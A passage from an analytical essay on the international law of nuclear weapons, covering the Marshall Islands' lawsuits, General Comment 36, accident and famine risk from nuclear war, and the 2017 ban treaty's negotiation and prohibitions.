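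The claims against the United Kingdom rested on both Article VI and customary law. The Marshall Islands alleged that Britain had:

- failed to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and conclude them;
- improved its nuclear weapons and planned to keep them indefinitely, instead of negotiating an end to the arms race;
- effectively prevented the non-nuclear majority from fulfilling its own part of the duty, by opposing its efforts to start negotiations.

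The Marshall Islands asked the Court to order Britain to comply with its disarmament obligations within a year, if necessary by starting negotiations itself. The British government had told Parliament in 2006 and 2010 that renewing its nuclear force was consistent with the NPT.

India and Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so the claims against them depended on customary international law. The cases could have settled whether the duty to disarm binds states outside the treaty, which the 1996 opinion had left unclear.

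Britain raised five objections. The first was that no dispute existed when the Marshall Islands sued. In two more, it argued that reservations in the two states' declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction excluded the case. The last two were that the Court could not proceed without the other nuclear-armed states and that a judgment would have no practical effect. On 5 October 2016 the Court upheld the first objection and did not rule on the others.

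### Why the Court found no dispute

The Court can decide only a "dispute", which its case law describes as a disagreement about law or fact in which one side positively opposes the other's claim. In 2016 the judges added that the evidence must show the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware" of this opposition. The respondent must normally have been aware before the applicant filed its case.

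The judges accepted that a state need not formally protest or warn that it intends to sue. But the Marshall Islands had never raised its complaint directly with Britain, even when senior British officials visited. It relied mainly on two speeches at international meetings. In September 2013 its foreign minister had urged the nuclear-armed states "to intensify efforts" on disarmament. The judges read this as encouragement rather than an accusation.

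The second speech was much closer to a legal claim. At a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014, the Marshall Islands said that states with nuclear arsenals "are failing to fulfil their legal obligations" to negotiate. The judges found that this did not establish a dispute either, because the conference was about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, the Marshall Islands did not say what Britain in particular had done wrong, and Britain did not attend. They also found no dispute in the two countries' opposite votes on a General Assembly resolution calling for urgent compliance with disarmament obligations, since a government may vote against a long resolution for many reasons.

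India and Pakistan had attended the Nayarit conference, but the judges reached the same conclusion in their cases. The votes were:

| Respondent | No dispute existed | The case could not proceed |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 8 to 8, decided by the president's casting vote | 9 to 7 |
| India | 9 to 7 | 10 to 6 |
| Pakistan | 9 to 7 | 10 to 6 |

Judge Peter Tomka accounts for the difference between the two columns. According to The Wire, an Indian news site, he believed there was a dispute but that the Court could not decide it without the other nuclear-armed states. Vice-President Abdulqawi Yusuf voted with the majority in the Indian and Pakistani cases but not in the British one.

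In 1996 the judges had not divided according to whether their own countries had nuclear weapons. This time all eight who upheld Britain's objection came from nuclear-armed states (France, Britain, China, the United States, India and Russia) or states under American nuclear protection (Japan and Italy). This made the result harder to defend to the states that had lost. It does not prove bias, and two of the judges on the other side, from Slovakia and Australia, also came from countries under American nuclear protection. Alvarez-Jimenez wrote in *The International Law Gaze* that the Court had "bowed to nuclear weapons States".

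### The dissenters on awareness

In his dissenting opinion, the Australian judge James Crawford wrote that neither the Court nor its predecessor had ever dismissed an entire case because no dispute existed when it began. He called the requirement that the respondent be aware of the claim new. Earlier judgments had sometimes mentioned such awareness, but only as a fact that helped to show a dispute. In 1925 the Court's predecessor had said that an applicant could meet the condition that a dispute exist on its own and at any time, simply by pointing out that the other government's attitude conflicted with its own views.

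Crawford's second argument was that it made little sense to dismiss a case over a defect the applicant could cure by filing again. The Court had sometimes overlooked such defects. For instance, it went ahead with a case between Croatia and Serbia although Serbia had not been a UN member when Croatia sued. If awareness was all that was missing in 2016, the Marshall Islands could in principle supply it with a letter and file again.

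He also thought the majority had looked for the wrong kind of disagreement. Governments had argued about Article VI in international meetings for years, and a small state could take a side without writing to each opponent. The Court had accepted in 1962 that countries with a common complaint need not go through the "pretence" of individual negotiations once they have negotiated as a group. He believed the Marshall Islands had taken a side at Nayarit, and everyone knew Britain had nuclear weapons.

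Crawford agreed with the majority that filing a lawsuit cannot by itself create the dispute, since the requirement that a dispute exist would then mean nothing. In his dissent, Yusuf called the awareness test a "clear" and "undesirable" departure from the International Court of Justice's earlier decisions. Even Bhandari, who voted with the majority, argued in his separate opinion for less emphasis on awareness.

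The majority's best argument was that, in fairness, a state should have a chance to answer an accusation before it has to answer a lawsuit. That concern is reasonable when a complaint is new, but it is less convincing here, because non-nuclear states had been making this complaint about Article VI for decades and Britain had already defended its compliance in Parliament. Still, the Marshall Islands could easily have avoided the problem. Judge Gros had faulted Australia in 1974 for expressing regret about French tests without calling them unlawful. Forty years later, a diplomatic note to Britain that named the breach might have changed the 8 to 8 vote.

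Such a note would not have guaranteed a ruling on disarmament, because Tomka's objection would have remained. The objection is serious, since no state can conclude negotiations alone and the Court cannot order absent states to join them. Crawford answered that a state can break a duty to negotiate by its own conduct, for example by refusing to take part, and that a court can rule on that conduct without judging any other state.

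After the judgment, Britain could no longer claim to be unaware of the complaint. But in February 2017 it changed its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about nuclear weapons or nuclear disarmament, unless the other four NPT nuclear-weapon states have also accepted jurisdiction and are parties to the case. A new application by the Marshall Islands would therefore almost certainly fail for lack of jurisdiction.

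The judges had said nothing to weaken the duty to disarm. In Pakistan's case, the International Court of Justice (2016) explained that it had no power to decide the merits, which included whether a customary duty to disarm exists and how far it extends.

### The suit in the American courts

The Marshall Islands also sued the United States in a federal court in California on the day it filed in The Hague. This suit did not depend on American consent to the World Court's jurisdiction, and the US Constitution makes treaties part of the country's law. The trial judge dismissed the case in February 2015, and the federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States* (2017).

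The appeals judges held that Article VI is not "self-executing", meaning that American courts cannot enforce it unless Congress passes a law implementing it. They read it as a promise between governments to negotiate, which was for the president and Congress to carry out. They also thought that a court had no workable standard for deciding what good-faith disarmament talks require or when "an early date" has passed. They added that ordering the president to open negotiations would intrude on his control of foreign policy.

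The United States and Britain both accept that Article VI binds them, and neither the American judges nor the World Court said they were free to ignore it. But the Marshall Islands could not find a court with the power to decide whether either country was complying. In practice, each nuclear-weapon state still judged its own compliance, and other states could dispute that judgment only politically.

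### The right to life and General Comment 36

The next authoritative statement came from the UN Human Rights Committee, eighteen independent experts who monitor compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Opponents of nuclear weapons had cited the treaty's right to life in 1996. On 30 October 2018 the Committee adopted *General comment No. 36* (2018), which sets out how it interprets that right.

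Paragraph 66 of the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 (2018) states that threatening or using nuclear weapons is "incompatible with respect for the right to life" and could be a crime under international law. It makes no exception for a state whose survival is at stake. It also says that states must stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, destroy existing stockpiles, respect their obligations to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith, and provide reparation to victims of nuclear use and testing.

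The 2018 comment was in some ways more cautious about possession than the 1984 one. In 1984 the UN Human Rights Committee had said that states should prohibit the production, testing, possession, deployment and use of nuclear weapons and recognise them as crimes against humanity. One member, Mr Bouzid, reminded his colleagues of this passage during the drafting of the new comment, according to the Committee's meeting record. In 2018 the Committee instead asked states to destroy their stockpiles "in accordance with their international obligations". A nuclear-weapon state can argue that its existing obligations set no date for doing so.

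The Arms Control Association's *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD* reported that several nuclear-armed states had objected during the drafting that weapons of mass destruction fell outside the Covenant. This objection is weak as a complete answer, because the World Court had held in 1996 that the right to life continues to apply in war, and a nuclear strike would kill a great many people. It has more force against the passages on proliferation and disarmament, whose content comes from other treaties. These states can also point out that the Court judged wartime killings by the law of armed conflict and left open whether using nuclear weapons could be lawful in an extreme case, and a committee of experts has no obvious authority to settle that question.

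General comments are not binding, but they carry weight as interpretations of the Covenant. In a 2010 case between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the World Court said that it should give "great weight" to the Committee's views, though it need not follow them. Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states are parties to the Covenant (China has signed but not ratified it), so the Committee can question them about nuclear policy when it reviews their reports.

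The UN Human Rights Committee cannot order any of the nine nuclear-armed states to disarm. Individuals can bring complaints only against states that have accepted a separate protocol, and of the nine only France and Russia have done so. The Committee's findings on these complaints are not enforceable judgments. Complainants must also show that they are victims. In 1996 the Committee rejected a complaint by residents of French Polynesia about France's last underground tests, because they had not shown that the tests put their lives at a sufficiently real risk.

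## The case from humanitarian consequences and accident risk, 2010 to 2016

The lawyers who addressed the Court in 1995 argued mostly about deliberate attacks, and defenders of deterrence could always point to a small strike on warships at sea. From 2010 many non-nuclear governments argued instead that a state that keeps nuclear weapons ready to fire exposes everyone to some chance of catastrophe, whatever it intends to do with them. Defenders can't answer this with the warship example, because nobody can promise that a war begun by mistake will stay small.

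### The conferences in Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

The change began within the NPT. In its conclusions, the NPT Review Conference (2010) expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". The phrase "any use" covers small strikes as well as large ones, and the five nuclear-weapon states had taken part in the conference, so critics could cite the sentence against them. But in the preceding paragraph the conference said that steps towards disarmament should rest on undiminished security for all, which gave those five states a reason to move slowly. At the conference, they also rejected calls to start negotiating a convention to eliminate nuclear weapons.

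Norway then held a conference on the effects of nuclear explosions in Oslo on 4 and 5 March 2013. Delegates came from 127 countries, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Conference* (2013). They heard experts describe what a detonation would do and how emergency services would cope. The foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, concluded in the ministry's *Chair's summary Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2013) that probably no state or international body could give the survivors adequate help. This finding matters most to countries without nuclear weapons, because they cannot stop other states from having them and, if Eide was right, cannot protect themselves by preparing for the consequences.

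Mexico hosted a second conference in Nayarit in February 2014, where the Marshall Islands made the speech it later relied on in court. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study published by the London research institute Chatham House, puts the attendance at 146 states. The Mexican chair went further than Eide had, concluding that states have usually prohibited a type of weapon before eliminating it and that the time had come for a diplomatic process leading to new binding law.

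The third conference, in Vienna on 8 and 9 December 2014, drew 158 states. Austria's *Report and Summary of Findings of the Conference* (2014) shows how far the agenda had widened. Delegates discussed the likelihood of authorised and unauthorised nuclear use and the applicable law, as well as health, farming and migration. *Nuclear Impact Meeting Is Largest Yet* (Reif, 2015) reported that many delegates wanted humanitarian considerations at the core of all disarmament talks.

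The United States and the United Kingdom attended for the first time at the Vienna conference in 2014. In *UK intervention at the Vienna Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014), the British ambassador, Susan le Jeune d'Allegeershecque, agreed that the use of nuclear weapons could have devastating humanitarian consequences. A government can accept this and still support deterrence, because the worse a nuclear war would be, the more reason everyone has to avoid starting one. After Vienna, the main disagreement was over how likely such a war is and whether deterrence makes it less likely.

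### From the Pledge to a negotiating mandate

Austria ended the Vienna conference with a pledge to work to "stigmatise, prohibit, and eliminate" nuclear weapons because of their consequences and risks, as the European Leadership Network reported. Other governments endorsed the text, and in May 2015 it became the Humanitarian Pledge, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Third Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons, Vienna 2014*. About two-thirds of the world's countries eventually promised to help "fill the legal gap", the lack of a general ban that the Court had noted in 1996.

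In 2014 the New Agenda Coalition, which had pressed for the disarmament promises of 2000, suggested to NPT members that a ban treaty could be one of the "effective measures" that Article VI requires them to negotiate. On that view, the non-nuclear states would be carrying out their own part of Article VI by negotiating a ban, even if the five nuclear-weapon states stayed away.

In 2015 the General Assembly set up a working group on legal measures for achieving and maintaining a world without nuclear weapons. The group's report, adopted in August 2016, recommended that states begin negotiating a binding instrument in 2017 to prohibit the weapons. In October the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the plan by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. North Korea was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour. The full Assembly approved the plan on 23 December.

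About 64 per cent of UN members voted for negotiations in the committee, compared with the 42 per cent who had voted in 1994 to ask the Court for an opinion. The humanitarian conferences probably explain some of the increase. But a government could support a new treaty without believing that existing law prohibited nuclear weapons. The vote is therefore better evidence that most states objected to the weapons than that most considered them illegal.

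### Thirteen near misses

Much of the evidence on accidents came from *Too Close for Comfort*, which Chatham House published in April 2014, between the second and third conferences. The Swiss and Austrian governments supported the project, and Austria also hosted the Vienna conference. This overlap is a reason to look closely at how the researchers chose and interpreted their cases, though it doesn't make the research wrong.

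They looked for occasions when someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgment or misperception. They left out accidents with the weapons themselves, such as a bomber crashing with bombs on board. Using declassified documents, testimony and interviews, they described thirteen cases between 1962 and 2002:

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| A war or crisis escalated | British and American forces in the Cuban missile crisis (two cases, October 1962); Israel in the 1973 war; India and Pakistan in 1999 and in 2001–02 |
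| A warning system gave a false alarm, or its operators misread a signal | American exercise tape (1979); American computer chip (1980); Soviet satellite system (1983); research rocket that Russia mistook for a missile (1995) |
| Messages failed or misled | Soviet forces around Cuba (October 1962); a spy's warning signal in Moscow (November 1962) |
| One side feared that an exercise was cover for an attack | NATO's Able Archer exercise (1983) |
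| Leaders lost control of the command system | Attempted coup in the Soviet Union (1991) |

Lewis and colleagues concluded that the world had been lucky. They found that in several of the cases individuals had prevented disaster by using their own judgment, often against the rules. Communications between governments were also less reliable than people tend to assume. The United States failed to get through to China on their hotline in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane.

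The researchers said their list might be nearly complete or might show only a small part of the total, because governments keep such incidents secret. It includes no case from France, China or North Korea, and the researchers warned against treating a lack of known incidents as evidence of safety. Britain and the United States look worse partly because they release more of their records. The researchers also invited other interpretations of the cases.

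Its main conclusion was that the risk is high, because inadvertent use is more likely than people had thought and the consequences would be so serious. The cases support the claim that the probability is above zero, but they can't show how far above, since the researchers picked the most alarming incidents they could find and had no way to measure how close each one came to nuclear use.

### The false alarm of September 1983

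On the night of 25 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering another officer's shift at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight an alarm sounded. The data indicated that the United States had launched five Minuteman missiles at the Soviet Union. Petrov checked the system, and further reports also indicated an attack.

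Relations between the two countries were very bad. About three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and the Soviet leadership feared a surprise nuclear attack. Petrov had instructions to tell his superiors about the launch immediately, because the Soviet Union would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate.

He doubted the alarm because Soviet planners expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and because the system could not identify the missiles' trails. He reported a false alarm without being certain that it was one. Finding out whether he was right would take another fifteen to twenty minutes, longer than the time available for retaliation. If he had reported a genuine attack, Soviet leaders might have had to decide whether to fire before anyone could check.

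No missiles arrived. Petrov later suggested that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from American territory as missile launches. He attributed his decision to "a funny feeling in my gut", and Lewis and colleagues think his scientific background also helped him question the data.

It is less clear how near this came to war. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that someone higher in the chain of command might have reached the same conclusion as Petrov. They also cite Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet general, for the view that false alarms were frequent because the technology was unreliable. Frequent alarms create more chances for a mistake, but officers also learn from them not to believe every alarm. Much of the account comes from interviews Petrov gave from 1999 onwards, long after the event.

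### Do near misses show that safeguards work?

None of the thirteen incidents ended in a nuclear explosion, which a defender of deterrence can take as evidence that the system is safe. *"On the brink"—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) re-examined the claimed close calls since 1945. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites Tertrais as arguing that none of them came close to nuclear war, and contrasts him with Lewis and colleagues. The disagreement is hard to settle because the same incident can support either side.

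The two American false alarms fit Tertrais's view best. In November 1979 someone fed data from a test scenario into the missile warning system, which then showed a Soviet attack. Staff checked a separate radar network and found nothing. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another alarm. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, was told by telephone that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way, and then that there were 2,200. About a minute before he was due to call President Carter, he was told in a third call that no other warning system had detected them. In both cases a second source exposed the error, as a well-designed safeguard should.

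Petrov's case fits less well, because the safeguard was one officer's willingness to depart from his instructions, and a different officer might have followed them. The American cases are also only partly reassuring, because the second false alarm came less than seven months after the first, when the authorities had already changed the rules on how much evidence a warning needed.

The thirteen incidents are too few to show that the safeguards are reliable. If each had carried an independent 10 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of all thirteen ending safely would have been 0.9 to the thirteenth power, or about 25 per cent. If each had carried only a 1 per cent risk, that chance would have been about 88 per cent. The safe outcomes therefore favour the lower figure, but they do not rule out the higher one.

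The comparison with airlines also suggests that disclosure could answer the objection properly. Lewis and colleagues point out that airlines learn from accidents because investigators publish detailed findings and outsiders can check what has changed. Governments withhold most of the equivalent information about nuclear weapons. If the safeguards are as good as Tertrais's argument implies, the nuclear-armed states have records that could prove it.

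### How a small annual risk adds up

Even a small risk becomes considerable if a state runs it every year. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war in any one year is *p*, that it stays the same, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of avoiding war for one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of avoiding it for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one nuclear war in that time is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over 80 years this gives:

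| Annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of no war in 80 years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 0.35% | 76% | 24% |
| 1% | 45% | 55% |
| 3% | 9% | 91% |

If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, a war becomes more likely than not after about 69 years, and if it is 0.1 per cent, after about 693. The statistician Nate Silver has assumed roughly 0.35 per cent a year for a large-scale war, but nobody can derive such a figure from the historical record.

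The table's middle column shows why. No state has used nuclear weapons in war in the roughly 80 years since 1945. That record would be expected if the annual chance of use were 0.1 per cent, unsurprising at 1 per cent and possible even at 3 per cent. It makes a very high annual risk unlikely, but cannot show whether the risk is one that most people might tolerate or one that few would.

Baum and colleagues tried to make progress by breaking the problem into parts. They listed fourteen ways a nuclear war could start, such as a false alarm or the escalation of a conventional war, and compiled sixty historical incidents that might have led to one. If researchers knew how often each kind of incident occurs and how often it leads to war, they could add up the risks. Baum and colleagues did not attempt this calculation because their figures would have been largely guesswork.

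One difficulty is deciding what counts as an incident. Bennett's chapter on using case studies to assess nuclear risk lists twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously considered it or might have done so, and separately lists thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation. Witnesses also disagree about what happened. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the submarine's commander ordered the torpedo readied for launch and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow it. In others, Arkhipov only calmed him down, and the submarine was never close to firing.

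The annual chance also changes. It was presumably higher in October 1962 than in a quiet year, and it depends on who is in power, how many states have the weapons and how quickly they can launch them. Baum and colleagues correctly observe that the total risk keeps growing for as long as the weapons exist, but it need not grow towards certainty. If the annual chance began at 1 per cent and halved every ten years, the total risk would never exceed about 18 per cent. A supporter of deterrence could therefore accept the arithmetic and argue for making the weapons safer instead of abolishing them.

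Taking nuclear forces off high alert would make them harder to launch by mistake, but also easier for an enemy to destroy in a surprise attack, so it might do less to discourage one. These calculations also leave out the wars that might break out between great powers if nobody had nuclear weapons. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that deterrence brings the probability of nuclear war close to zero, while Scott Sagan replied that accidents and false alarms keep it from falling that low. A complete assessment would need figures for both the wars that deterrence prevents and the ones it might cause, but there are no reliable figures for either.

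Governments have nonetheless sometimes decided how much risk is acceptable. Lewis and colleagues describe a 1955 report in which an American army office based its limits for accidental nuclear explosions on the damage from earthquakes and other natural disasters in the United States over the previous fifty years. The office accepted a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that a hydrogen bomb would explode by accident inside the country. It accepted a 1 in 125 chance each year for the less powerful atomic bomb, which would mean a 47 per cent chance of at least one accidental explosion over 80 years. People in other countries had no part in setting these limits.

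The accident argument is strongest here as an argument about consent. A non-nuclear state does not need to prove that the annual chance of war is 1 per cent to object that others chose its level of risk. New Zealand argued in 1973 that a state creating a radiation risk should justify it to the people exposed, and the same demand applies to the risk of war. The nuclear-armed states can offer deterrence as the justification, but without a credible estimate of the risk, other states cannot judge whether the benefit outweighs it.

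### Hunger in countries outside the war

The conferences also considered harm to people far from any target. Radiation had been central to the cases of the 1970s and to the Court's opinion, but after 2010 campaigners put more emphasis on the food supply. Nuclear explosions over cities would start very large fires. If enough smoke rose high into the atmosphere, it could spread around the world and block sunlight long enough to ruin harvests.

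Lewis and colleagues report research suggesting that even a limited nuclear war could put up to two billion people at risk of starvation in this way. One source for the figure is a 2013 report by Ira Helfand for the physicians' organisation IPPNW. How many of those at risk would die would depend on food stocks, whether exporting countries kept selling grain, and how well governments shared out what was left. Another 2013 study, by Alan Robock and Lili Xia, examined how a nuclear war in South Asia would affect rice production in mainland China, which need not have taken part in the war.

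Predictions of this kind depend on estimates of how many weapons the two sides would fire and at what, how much of each city would burn, how much soot the fires would produce, how high it would rise and how long it would stay there. Rain soon removes soot that stays low, so a modest change in the assumptions about fire can make a large difference to the predicted harvest. Lewis and colleagues describe the most extreme prediction, a nuclear winter, as controversial, but they also report that American war planners underestimated fire damage for decades.

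If the central claim is right, it extends the older legal arguments, but famine only partly fits Nauru's argument about neutrality and fallout. A harvest that fails because smoke has dimmed the sun is physical damage inside a neutral country, much like contamination by fallout. But hunger caused by a distant war raising the price of imported rice is closer to a loss of trade, which neutrality has not traditionally covered. Injury is also hard to prove under the no-harm rule, because before a nuclear war it can only be modeled.

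### The UN scientific panel

The United Nations published a study of the climatic and other global effects of nuclear war in 1988. In 2023, scientists advising the members of the ban treaty recommended a new study covering the weeks to decades after a war and how its effects might compound each other, according to Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, recalled in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026) that Ireland and New Zealand sponsored the proposal in the General Assembly. The Assembly established the panel on 24 December 2024.

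According to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, twenty-one experts, appointed by the Secretary-General and serving in a personal capacity, are to examine how a nuclear war would affect climate, farming, health and the world economy at local, regional and planetary scale. They first met in September 2025. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event to the NPT Review Conference* (2026) describes their consultation with governments and campaigners in April 2026, during the NPT review conference in New York. UNODA's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* lists a further session scheduled for September 2026 in Geneva. The final report is due in 2027, too late for the ban treaty's first Review Conference.

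A UN panel could be more convincing to sceptical governments than research associated with campaigners, if it appears impartial. After the first meeting, Masao Tomonaga, a deputy chair and a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters that the panel hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. His experience is a good reason to include him, but a critic could object that he had announced a conclusion before the research began, and that the conclusion was stronger than the famine estimates support.

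The panel's mandate covers the effects of a nuclear war but not its likelihood. The panel's report may therefore narrow the dispute over soot and harvests, but it will not reduce the uncertainty about the annual probability of war.

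## What the 2017 ban treaty prohibits and requires

By 2016, supporters and opponents of a ban treaty mostly agreed that no existing rule prohibited nuclear weapons everywhere and in all circumstances. They disagreed about whether this was a "legal gap" that governments should fill.

### The argument over a legal gap

The United Nations' *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2016), the report of the General Assembly's working group, records that many states thought the law still lacked general prohibitions on possessing, producing and using nuclear weapons, as well as measures for eliminating them. Others thought that the NPT and the decisions of its review conferences already provided the framework needed for disarmament.

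One argument for a legal gap was that the law treated nuclear weapons differently from other weapons. Treaties prohibit the use of chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, and the Norwegian lawyer Nystuen (2016), in *Multilateral negotiations on nuclear disarmament*, thought it inconsistent that no treaty prohibited the use of nuclear weapons worldwide. She accepted that general humanitarian law already allowed very few uses of them, if any.

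Austria's argument relied on Article VI of the NPT, which requires "effective measures" for disarmament without naming any. *On balance and choices at day three of the OEWG* (Gandenberger and Acheson, 2016) describes the debate on this point in the open-ended working group (OEWG). Austria said that states had filled the NPT's gaps on non-proliferation with later measures and should now do the same for disarmament. The Netherlands called the gap hypothetical. Mexico replied that governments interpreted Article VI so differently that there clearly was a gap.

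Canada denied the legal gap most directly. In a paper quoted in HuffPost's *Nukes, Gaps, and International Law* (2016), it argued that a missing rule is a gap only if it prevents states from dealing with something "inherently 'illegal'", and that neither using nor possessing nuclear weapons was illegal under customary law. Canada was right that states can deliberately leave a subject unregulated, but its claim about use is hard to reconcile with the 1996 opinion, in which the Court found that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful.

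Some lawyers rejected the word "gap" for the opposite reason. They believed that customary law already prohibited nuclear weapons, so the problem was that some states did not comply. The HuffPost contributor considered the dispute a digression, because most participants agreed that no categorical ban existed and disagreed about whether to create one. That seems right, because in 1996 the Court could only tell states what the law was, not whether to change it.

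Most umbrella states wanted slower change. The Arms Control Association's *Momentum Builds for Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2016) describes their "building blocks" plan, which began with steps such as reducing the number of weapons, bringing the test-ban treaty into force and negotiating an end to the production of bomb material, and ended with a general disarmament agreement. Gandenberger and Acheson objected that only the nuclear-armed states could take most of these steps, whereas other states could negotiate a ban without them.

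### The negotiations and the vote of 7 July 2017

The negotiating conference met in New York from 27 to 31 March and from 15 June to 7 July 2017, with Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica presiding. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, including North Korea, which had voted for the negotiations. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend. It had abstained in the 2016 vote on holding the talks, although its parliament wanted it to vote in favour and the United States pressed it to vote against, according to DutchNews.nl's *The Netherlands abstains in UN nuclear weapons vote* (2016).

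Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the nuclear weapon ban treaty negotiations* dates the treaty's first draft to 22 May, less than seven weeks before the final vote. On 7 July the Netherlands objected to adopting the text without a vote. The conference then adopted it by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. The 122 were not all UN members, because the conference had also given voting rights to the Holy See and the State of Palestine, as America (2017), a Catholic magazine, reported.

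In its explanation of vote, the Netherlands gave three reasons for opposing the treaty. It said that Article 1 was incompatible with its commitments to NATO, and that most delegations had rejected a "temporality clause" it had proposed to resolve this. It also considered the treaty "in essence, not verifiable". Finally, it thought the text put the treaty above the NPT and created a second review process that would compete with the NPT's.

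Singapore's objections were narrower. The United Nations' *Conference to Negotiate Legally Binding Instrument Banning Nuclear Weapons Adopts Treaty* reports Singapore's view that the new treaty should not affect rights and duties under other agreements, including the NPT and the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea. Singapore wanted more time to remove legal uncertainty. It lies on one of the world's busiest straits, where foreign warships have rights of passage, so it had a practical interest in whether a ban would restrict that passage. It was still raising these concerns in November 2025.

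A vote to adopt a treaty does not commit a state to join it, and some of the 122 states that voted in favour had doubts. Sweden said that voting against the treaty would "evade an obligation", but it disagreed with several provisions. The Marshall Islands, which had sued the nuclear-armed states three years earlier, said it would have to weigh the treaty against its alliance with the United States and its need for defence.

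### The reasons in the preamble

The preamble of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) combines legal arguments with arguments about humanitarian harm and the risk of accidents. The treaty's members state that a nuclear weapon could detonate "by accident, miscalculation or design" and that this risk concerns the security of all humanity. They add that the effects would cross borders and harm food supplies and future generations, and that nobody could deal with them adequately. They also acknowledge the suffering of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors and of people harmed by nuclear tests, and the disproportionate effect of nuclear activities on indigenous peoples.

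The legal part of the preamble lists the main rules of humanitarian law. The members then state that any use of nuclear weapons would violate the law of armed conflict and be "abhorrent" to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, two phrases from the Martens Clause.

This statement goes further than the Court's reply E, which included the word "generally". Sweden told the conference that it did not accept the statement as a description of existing law and preferred the Court's wording. The 122 votes are therefore weak evidence of *opinio juris*, as was the 2016 vote for negotiations.

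The statement is still consistent with the claim that there was a gap to fill, because humanitarian law governs how states fight. Even if that law forbids every use of nuclear weapons, it does not stop a state from building or storing them in peacetime.

### What members promise never to do

Under Article 1, each member accepts seven prohibitions that apply "never under any circumstances". Some of them repeat duties that non-nuclear states already had under the NPT:

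| Clause | What a member may not do | What the NPT already required |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Develop, test, make, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons | Non-nuclear members could not make or acquire them |
| (b) | Transfer the weapons, or control over them, to anyone | The five nuclear-weapon states had this duty |
| (c) | Receive the weapons or control over them | Non-nuclear members had this duty |
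| (d) | Use the weapons or threaten to use them | Nothing |
| (e) | Assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty forbids | The five could not help a non-nuclear state to obtain the weapons |
| (f) | Seek or receive help with anything the treaty forbids | Non-nuclear members could not seek help in making the weapons |
| (g) | Allow anyone to station, install or deploy the weapons on its territory | Nothing explicit |

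The ban on threats in clause (d) is unusual. Nystuen noted before the negotiations that no other weapons treaty deals with threats, because such treaties exist to strengthen humanitarian law. The UN Charter prohibits threats of force, but governments that practise deterrence rely on its exception for self-defence. Clause (d) has no such exception, so a member may not threaten nuclear retaliation even against an aggressor.

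The treaty does not define a threat. In the Scottish Trident case, judges held that deploying nuclear weapons without a specific target was not a threat. A member of the treaty could not use that reasoning to keep its weapons, because clause (a) forbids possession whether or not it amounts to a threat.

Clause (d) also affects members that have never had nuclear weapons, because clause (e) forbids them to encourage anyone to do what clause (d) prohibits. A member that asked a non-member ally to threaten nuclear retaliation on its behalf would probably break the treaty, even though the treaty does not bind the ally.

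### How far the assistance clause reaches

Members may not assist a prohibited activity "in any way". Dall (2017), in *Nuclear Ban Treaty Issues Brief*, reports that many supporters of the ban read the treaty's core prohibitions as covering any military planning that includes nuclear weapons. On this reading, a member could not sit on an alliance committee that discusses nuclear strategy, even if it contributed no weapons or aircraft.

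A government that preferred a narrow reading could argue that assisting an activity means making a real contribution to a particular prohibited act, such as building a warhead or preparing a strike, and that merely belonging to an alliance with a nuclear-armed state is not enough. The negotiations give this reading some support. Ecuador regretted that Article 1 did not mention transit, financing or military preparations for nuclear use, which suggests that it did not think clause (e) clearly covered them. Argentina and Iran also regretted the omission of transit, but Peru understood the clause to cover it.

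The phrase "in any way" and the separate word "encourage" favour the broad reading, at least for planning. A state that helps to decide when an ally should fire nuclear weapons does more than belong to an alliance. The narrow reading is stronger for transit, because several delegations voted for the text knowing that it did not mention transit.

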